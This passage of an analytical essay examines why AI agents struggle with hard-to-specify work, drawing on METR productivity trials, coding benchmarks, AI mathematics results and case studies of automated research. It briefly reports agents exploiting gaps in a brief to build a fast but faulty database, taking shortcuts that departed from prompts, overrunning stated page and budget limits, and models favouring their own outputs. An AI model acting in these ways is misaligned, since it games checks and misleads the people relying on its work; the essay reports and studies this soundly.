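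An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to being able to replace a skilled newcomer on their first day than an established employee for a day, and only for half of the tasks, provided someone has written them out in full. A human newcomer also gets to know the job within a few months. An agent can read a large code base much faster than a contractor can, which makes up for some of the difference, but it won't find what the team never wrote down.

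The horizon also depends on the standard for success. In the merge study, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on SWE-bench Verified at about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. METR stresses that the range of task lengths is narrow and that the trend over time is too noisy to interpret. If both horizons were doubling at the same rate, the one based on maintainers' decisions would lag by two to three doublings, so the gap would be a delay rather than a permanent barrier.

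### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also looked for a barrier of this kind by scoring METR's longer tasks for "messiness". They counted how many of 16 features of real work each task had, such as a situation that changes while the agent is working or mistakes it cannot undo. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

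This is some of the better evidence that illegibility costs are temporary, since we would expect slower progress on messier tasks if mess were a fundamental obstacle. But the tasks covered only a small range of messiness. The average task had about 3 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Every task also needed a score that a program could calculate, which ruled out work whose quality only a client or colleague can judge. The study therefore can't show whether progress on very messy tasks is also as fast as it was on the slightly messy ones.

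Time horizons have also become hard to measure for the best models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that, with its current tasks, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and few of METR's tasks are long enough. Adding longer ones is expensive because skilled people have to spend days on each to establish how long it takes a human. Longer tasks may also be harder to keep self-contained, since a month of real work nearly always involves other people. A claim that a late-2026 model has a horizon of 40 hours would therefore depend mostly on extrapolating beyond the data.

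### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

The benchmark behind the merge study, SWE-bench Verified, has since lost most of its value. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after people checked its tasks to remove unfair ones, and dropped it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons. Models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions, and some tests were faulty, including tests so narrow that they rejected correct solutions.

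Faulty tests of this kind may have led METR to overstate the gap, because it assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, when they might have merged some. METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes from 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. Correcting for this made little difference to the result. But the sample was small and not random, so it doesn't rule out a larger problem.

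OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months, and the company then audited that benchmark for similar flaws. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without a record of such audits that lists, among other things, the hidden requirements the tests assume. Even an automated test can contain an unwritten standard, such as an exact error message that the instructions never mentioned.

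### Grading code as a maintainer would

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark that can be run repeatedly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition released in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, and the agent has to infer the rest from the code and the project's general guidelines.

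For each task, the maintainer lists what a change must do to be mergeable. Some requirements are blockers, which would make a maintainer refuse the change outright. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all gets a weighted score for the requirements it meets. The grading combines several methods:

- ordinary tests of whether the code works
- running the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail
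- limits on which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change
- a language model that reviews the code for quality, following the maintainer's written criteria.

In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning the program issues. Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line, then printed the rest directly to wherever the function currently sends its output. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there, so the maintainer made this a blocker.

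The maintainer was able to write this standard down, but doing so took a lot of effort because somebody had to anticipate the mistake or see a model make it. The 40 hours per task also included building tests and trying to cheat them, but they give some idea of how long it takes to make a maintainer's judgement explicit enough for automatic grading. No maintainer would spend that long writing the brief for an ordinary fix.

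Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, makes the tasks larger and the grading stricter. The reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and there are 43 percent more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both.

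### Whether the gap is closing

Models' scores have risen on every version of the benchmark, but Cognition has changed it twice in five months, so scores are comparable only within the same version. The September scores below come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The newest score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Version | Model | Score |
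|---|---|---|
| 1.0, hardest 100 tasks (June) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.1, hardest 100 tasks (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% |
| 1.1, hardest 100 tasks (October) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 (October) | GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 (November) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

A score of 49.1 percent means that at least that share of the model's attempts cleared every blocker, because a passing attempt can score less than full marks. This is hard to compare with human performance because Lu and colleagues give no score for human programmers. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 percent of human changes that their own projects had merged, and FrontierCode may be stricter still. In 80 percent of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project merged,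 partly because its reviewers found subtle faults in the originals. A skilled human working from the same short instructions might score well below 100 percent.

The source also calls for caution, because Cognition sells coding agents and has an interest in showing that the work is hard. It also trains its own models, including SWE-2, which is on the leaderboard. But the newer version did not favour SWE-2, which fell from 50.0 percent on version 1.1 to 23.9 percent on 2.0, while GPT-6 Astra lost only about 10 points. Outsiders can now check some of this, since Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes the firm's own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks.

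SWE-2's fall could mean that weaker models are bad at inferring what a maintainer wants. However, a similar gap appears on Terminal-Bench 4, where, according to Cognition, the instructions spell out nearly everything. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 percent, SWE-2 27.3 percent and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, 21.5 percent. The three rank in the same order on FrontierCode 2.0. Three models are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that FrontierCode 2.0 partly measures the ability to do large, difficult tasks of any kind. That would also fit Greenblatt's suspicion that what looks like missing context is often a lack of skill.

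Researchers would need separate test results and maintainers' judgments on the same changes, as in METR's study, to tell whether the gap between the two is closing, but FrontierCode's headline score combines them. The newest model METR's maintainers reviewed is now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with the models of late 2026. Those models clearly meet maintainers' standards more often than their predecessors did, but they also pass more tests, so the gap could have shrunk, grown or stayed the same.

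METR points out that maintainers' standards could also change as agents write and review more of the code. If only agents read a program, nobody may care whether its layout is pleasant for people, and that part of the gap would disappear, much as Pasquato's model predicts. But METR thinks good tests, documentation and clear code are somewhat unlikely to stop mattering, because they become more useful as a project grows. With the half-converted warnings from the FrontierCode task, for example, the next programmer to change where warnings go, whether human or agent, would lose every line after the first.

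## Randomised trials with working professionals

A randomised trial can measure how much of a professional's time delegation takes in total, without timing each part separately. Researchers randomly assign when people may use AI, then compare how long the work takes with and without it. The time with AI includes prompting, waiting, review and rework.

In the best-known trial of this kind, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR with 16 open-source developers and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in their own projects, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use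 any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the average project had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. To get this figure, the researchers fitted the equation

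log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The ratio e^β is then the time with AI divided by the time without it, for tasks of the same expected difficulty. The forecast matters because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. A comparison of the raw averages would have shown a slowdown of 34 percent.

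It also matters that the developers defined their tasks before randomisation. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can go up when AI writes wordier code or a programmer splits the same work into smaller pieces.

### Feeling faster

Nearly everyone expected the opposite result, and even after the trial, the developers believed AI had made them faster. The table shows their estimates in minutes, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

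| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI didn't slow the developers down on the tasks where they expected it to save them the most time. They seem to have ranked the tasks fairly well by how much AI would help, but overestimated that help on all of them.

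The developers were free to ignore the AI, so any who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues suggest that over-optimism led them to use it too much. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial. People may well prefer an easier hour of work to a harder 50 minutes. But if they also think the easier hour took less time, surveys of how much time workers believe AI saves them will underestimate illegibility costs.

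### Where the time went

The researchers labelled screen recordings to see what developers were doing. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them, and they were idle for slightly more of the time. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of their time, and waiting took about 4 percent.

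In the 119-minute task above, that would be about 11 minutes of review and cleaning and 5 minutes of waiting. These 16 minutes don't account for the 19 extra minutes, and AI also saved some coding time, so prompting, idle time and other added time must have been substantial too. This calculation is rough because the usable recordings covered only 74 tasks and the researchers had labelled the shorter ones first.

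The developers spent much of their effort on output they threw away. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. For the rest, they either tried a new prompt or gave up. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted every change and did the work by hand. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56 percent often had to make major changes to it.

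### Unwritten project knowledge as a cause

Several developers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. One compared it to a new contributor who "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another said the team knew what data the code would have to handle, and that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions. The AI didn't know about that case, and the developer said this kind of background was very hard to supply.

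AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on tasks they could do from memory. It was more useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

However, the trial randomised access to AI, not the amount of context the AI received. The evidence about missing context comes mostly from interviews and from comparisons within small groups of tasks. Every project was fairly mature and every developer knew theirs well, so the trial can't separate an AI that lacked context from a person who was simply very fast. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations. They found some evidence for five: over-optimism, familiarity with the project, the size and complexity of the code, unreliable AI output, and unwritten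 context. They found evidence against six and couldn't tell about the other ten, which include these:

- **Overuse.** Some developers said that being in a study made them use AI more than was sensible.
- **Bigger tasks.** Developers wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. They may have been doing more, or the code may just have been wordier, and the difference could be due to chance.
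- **Too little practice.** Only 44 percent had used Cursor before, but the slowdown didn't shrink over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer known to have more experience was about 25 percent faster with AI. A second later reported having had over 100 hours, and including that person brings the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025, with better tools and a wider range of projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial.

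| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both follow-up results are consistent with no effect, but the change between the two trials is clearer than either result alone. If we treat the trials as independent, the results for the original developers and for those who returned differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. However, the ten who returned may not be typical of the original sixteen.

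METR (2026) thinks the true savings were probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Presumably many of them gained the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to say no.

Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

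An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 10 minutes on five of them and 60 minutes on the other five, so the average saving is 35 percent. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the tasks where AI saves 60 minutes, the average saving on the remaining six is 18 percent.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it was. Finally, developers who ran several agents at once often worked on one task while an agent handled another, and found it hard to say how long each had taken. If they counted the agent's running time as their own, work with AI would look slower than it was.

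METR still calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement. The developers sometimes did different kinds of tasks with AI, or produced work of different quality, so even accurate task times would not fully show what they gained or lost.

### Differences between tasks and developers

The blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to look for larger gains hidden in the average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates that AI saved 6 percent of the time overall. The estimated saving was 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, 5 percent on the others, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

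TFD then made a deliberately generous guess about the missing data. It assumed that half the developers and half the tasks were missing, that the missing developers gained as much as the best one in the sample, and that savings on the missing tasks were 7 percentage points higher. This gives an overall saving of about 20 percent.

The analysis gives no confidence intervals, and TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger difference, so the contrast between 5 and 12 percent may be mostly noise. The adjusted figure also covers only the tasks that developers were willing to submit. Cutting a job from 20 hours to 2 saves 90 percent of the time, far more than any saving in TFD's calculation.

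### Trials with a full brief

AI did much better in earlier trials where the task came with all the information needed. In an experiment with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, programmers recruited through Upwork wrote a basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that those with AI were 56 percent faster, with an interval of 21 to 89 percent. The models in that trial were weaker than those METR's developers used, so better AI can't explain the larger gain. The task was probably much more legible, and the programmers had no special knowledge of the code that the AI lacked.

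Field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company produced a result between those two. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports a combined 26 percent increase in completed tasks across 4,867 developers, with the largest gains among the less experienced. The developers were doing ordinary work in their own companies, but completing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean they got more work done.

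Studies of other professions from the same period show a similar pattern. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), Noy and Zhang found in 2023 that AI saved a lot of time on professional writing tasks, mostly for less skilled writers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that it helped consultants with some tasks and made them worse at others, with no obvious line between the two, which they called a "jagged frontier". In a study of a company's actual customer support conversations, average productivity rose by 14 to 15 percent, but novices gained 34 percent.

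Novices may gain more because AI gives them knowledge they lack. Experts already have it, and have to check whether the AI's suggestions fit everything else they know. But all these studies tested chatbots or tools that complete a sentence or a line of code, so they don't show how much a lawyer or consultant would gain from an agent that can read the whole case file.

Even short, well-defined tasks can go badly with an agent. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a very small comparison at a company, in which two developers did each task with an agent and two did it without. On the first day, those with the agent finished only 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit and were never faster. On one task, the developers without AI took 14 and 26 minutes, while both developers with the agent ran out of time at 30. Unlike METR's developers, they noticed the difficulty and rated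 the tasks slightly harder with the agent, although with so few people the result may depend on who did which task.

### Laboratory work without a supervisor

The 2025 trial closest to the TEA laser problem took place in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could help people do laboratory work they had never learned. According to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, which ran the trial, the 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and they had eight weeks to complete the tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time.

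The trial tested whether a model could replace the person who normally guides a beginner. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* notes that participants received all the materials but minimal instructions. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a kind often used in gene therapy. Because the participants were not professionals, the trial can't show what AI would save a trained biologist.

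In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. That is about four people versus five, far too few to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The AI group did better at 16 of 17 individual steps. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

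This fits the idea that models are better at helping with separate steps than with a long job in which every step must work. But a trial measures the model and its user together, so another possible explanation is that the participants didn't use the models well. In an essay on the trial, METR (2026) reports that 40 percent of participants never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have given the model information that a beginner couldn't put into words. As in METR's programming trial, most experts expected AI to help more than it did.

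### Why these trials are getting harder to run

Random assignment rules out the possibility that AI users finish sooner only because they are better workers or pick easier jobs. It can therefore show whether AI saves time overall, for the people and tasks in the trial. To find out how much of people's time illegible steps take up, researchers would also have to randomise how much context the AI gets. They could give some developers' agents detailed project notes and others none, then compare the hours people spent. OpenAI did something similar when it shortened GDPval's prompts, but it measured only the model's results, not the time people spent.

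Employers care about more than speed. In a survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how much faster they work and how much more valuable their work is.

The larger difficulty is finding people who will work without AI. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to this, and those who do will be less typical. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect.

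A third option, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI, is to randomise which model people get. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. But this design can't show how either group compares with people working without AI. The task was also highly legible, since anyone can measure how long a script takes to run.

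Trials are also slow. The Center for Global Development warns that one can take two years or more, by which time the model being tested may no longer be available. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. While it was running, AI companies released four new frontier models.

Researchers are therefore turning to records of what happens when companies adopt AI at different times. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms before and after they adopted coding assistants or agents. Agents increased the amount of code written by 30 percent, but the number of finished pieces of work rose by at most 12 percent and perhaps not at all. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This looks like an illegibility cost shifted from the person using the AI to the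 colleague reviewing the code. METR's trials did not count reviewers' time. The comparison assumes that firms that adopted AI early would otherwise have developed in the same way as those that adopted it late or never. Random assignment would have made that assumption much safer.

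## Case studies of AI carrying out research

Trials and company records measure how much time people save with AI, but they rarely show which step of a project went wrong. Accounts of individual research projects often do, because the researchers describe what they told the AI, what it produced and what they found when they checked it. These accounts suggest that an AI's success depends more on how much of the problem somebody wrote down beforehand than on how hard the problem is.

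### Mathematical problems stated in full

Open problems in mathematics are among the most legible research problems, because mathematicians agree on the exact statement and a proof either works or doesn't. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers in which an unreleased model made progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

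*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63 percent of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27 percent. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove part of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had ruled out such zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side.

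The model made no reported progress on more than 90% of the problems, but this hardly mattered because failures were cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress, which might pay a mathematician for a month or two.

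On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the original, and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed this shorter version.

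### What people still did

Somebody had to choose the 4,000 problems, and earlier mathematicians had done the less legible work of finding questions worth asking. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release partly on the grounds that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In a sense they had asked for it, by publishing the problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the objection to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all those strange new identities, though he still wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

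People also guided some of the research. Alpöge describes steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). OpenAI's partial result on the same problem did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computing than OpenAI's other results. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how many hints the other prompts contained.

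People still had to do much of the checking. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which left roughly 216 of the 372 problems for experts to check by reading. That can take a long time even when the problem is clear. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes a model's attempts at ten research-level problems earlier in the year, notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

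The October papers had errors too. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Fourteen more proofs needed repairs within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

Even with Lean, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this can be quick. For the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the reviewer reads nine lines instead of 199 pages, and those lines use the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library.

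Finally, people had to make the results understandable. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier batch, for which people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help before it wrote the Lean proofs. OpenAI's October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised better citations and clearer exposition in future. Aaronson thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He gives this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy for AI to do the understanding and applying as well. If they are, the work of explaining the results disappears, as Pasquato's model predicts for a process without humans.

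### Difficulty and illegibility are different things

A step can be difficult without being illegible. It is difficult if it takes a lot of skill or effort, even when everyone agrees what would count as success, and illegible if it is hard to specify beforehand. An AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might therefore still be unable to manage a student's project.

| | Easy to specify | Hard to specify |
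|---|---|---|
| Little skill or effort | Converting a star catalogue to another file format | Noticing that thirty clusters share an uncertainty of 0.01 |
| A lot of skill or effort | Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Choosing a question that will occupy a laboratory for five years |

A supervisor could assign the Riemann hypothesis in one sentence, even though mathematicians failed to prove it for 167 years. No supervisor could have assigned the task of spotting the placeholder in the star catalogue, which takes a few minutes.

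A long proof contains illegible steps, because no mathematician could write down rules for choosing which approach to try or when to abandon it. The model made those decisions itself. When it chose badly, the attempt failed, and nobody needed to find out why. A reliable test of the final result can therefore make up for steps that people can't specify, as the theory of chains also implies.

The star-cluster project has no such test. A paper based on the false uncertainties would look much like a correct one, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only weak evidence that an AI would notice the uncertainties were false.

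### Goals with a clear measure

Most research doesn't end in a theorem, but researchers can sometimes agree on a metric to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced these failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

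People had already done some of the least legible work by turning a worry such as "models flatter their users" into something a program could score. With a score, an agent can compare methods by trying them and depends much less on a sense of which idea is promising. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention other tasks with fixed scores where agents have beaten human experts, such as making small language models train more efficiently.

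A score is only useful if it covers what people want. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave an automated research program $50 and a brief in ordinary language to build a fast key-value store, a simple database that stores each piece of data under a name. The resulting database was fast but sometimes lost updates, so a user could save something and later find the old version. The brief didn't fully specify how several operations should behave together, and the program's design exploited that gap.

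In a second experiment by the same researchers, the resulting database was fast and scaled well, but manual inspection found a data race, a fault in which two operations interfere if they happen at the wrong moment. A program with a data race can still pass its tests because the fault may appear only under rare timings.

Zheng and colleagues argue that stronger models probably won't fix this, because plain-language instructions will stay ambiguous and a more capable agent may find subtler loopholes and produce more convincing faulty systems. They propose writing requirements in a formal language and having the agent prove that its code meets them.

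This seems too pessimistic about ordinary gaps. Any database engineer would assume that users want their updates kept, and a model with a better grasp of the field's norms could too. The argument is stronger for data races, because knowing that they are bad isn't enough to find one. Formal requirements would help with both, but somebody would still have to check that they describe what the users want, just as somebody has to compare a Lean statement with the original problem.

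### Nine projects described as to a colleague

The nine research tasks from the blog The Infinitesimal had less detailed specifications, and agents took about 15 minutes on each. Sasha Gusev, the geneticist who writes the blog, keeps a list of ideas for PhD rotations, which are short projects that let a new student try out a laboratory. He turned nine of these ideas into prompts. Each prompt specified a quantity to estimate, suggested how to simulate data and described what a good estimator should do, but left the method open. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted all nine tasks, at a total cost of about $60.

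Gusev's judgment that each output matched one or two months of a student's work is one expert's impression. He didn't give real students the same projects or ask another geneticist to grade the results. The projects were also more legible than the conversational prompts might suggest, because in a simulation the researcher chooses the true value, so an agent can check how close its estimate comes.

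The agents tended to choose simple methods over better ones that needed new derivations, and they sometimes took shortcuts that departed from the prompt. But in two of the 18 outputs, an agent used an existing method that Gusev hadn't thought of, and it worked very well.

Gusev also asked GPT-5.5 and Claude which of their outputs was better on each of the nine projects. GPT-5.5 preferred its own on seven and Claude preferred its own on eight, so they disagreed on at least six. When he had them rank all the outputs by quality and promise, two nearly identical solutions were placed one first and the other last. A researcher who relied on these models to pick the best attempt would have gained very little.

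Even the good outputs left Gusev unsure what to do with them, because they were too complete to use for teaching a student but didn't solve the underlying problem. A rotation is meant to help a student understand an area well enough to spend years on it and find new questions there. The agents had produced one or two months' worth of output, but Gusev didn't think it was worth as much as one or two months of a student's time.

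### Open-ended questions

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation to test agents on questions that had no score or simulated answer. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent worked on the central question of each paper without seeing the paper, and members of the original team then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

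The first question was how language models take on personas, or characters, and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when new data in a table no longer resembles the data a prediction model was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model usage, extra money for computing, and five days, later extended to six.

People stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a rewrite because the drafts were so hard to read. They gave no hints about the research.

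The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed computing faults, and sent drafts to outside reviewing tools and collected the replies by email. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The traits it studied looked hand-picked, and it gave little reason for using such a small training set.

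In the other paper, the agent tried a few warning signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Reviewer Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap". The reviewers did find a few minor results interesting.

Both reviewers thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the reviewers' own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up quickly after the first setback and moved to less ambitious claims. The agent on the second question rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, though it had more than 100 hours left.

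A supervisor can't easily specify when to drop a failed approach, as the star-cluster project showed. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to do so by telling the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second AI agent judged that they had done enough. The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. More time wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the agents lacked a sense of how to use it.

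Some failures had nothing to do with illegibility, because the instructions were perfectly clear.

| What the researchers specified | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| A paper of at most nine pages | Both ran onto a tenth page |
| $3,000 for using the model, with encouragement to spend what was left | One used just over a third, the other about 40 percent |
| One paid review each from the best reviewing tool | Only one agent used it |

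Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions as their software repeatedly condensed the record of earlier work. Better models or software could plausibly fix this problem of memory and attention, even if the agents learned nothing about what makes a good paper.

The agents got useful criticism on their drafts from AI reviewers, which raised many of the same faults as the human experts, including the hand-picked examples. But the AI reviews listed serious faults beside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They usually added caveats instead of redesigning an experiment. Across 15 rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that the reviewer could tell a good paper from a bad one.

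Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

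The main finding seems fairly robust to these objections. The reviewers gave specific reasons, and AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. When the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent also ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new, although it found a better dataset. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 too quickly, in just over two days. The models were among the best available in the summer of 2026, though companies have released stronger ones since.

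### Choosing between proposals

If AI could reliably tell good research ideas from bad ones, it could do much of the work these agents failed at. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this ability in *TASTE* by comparing models' preferences on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans.

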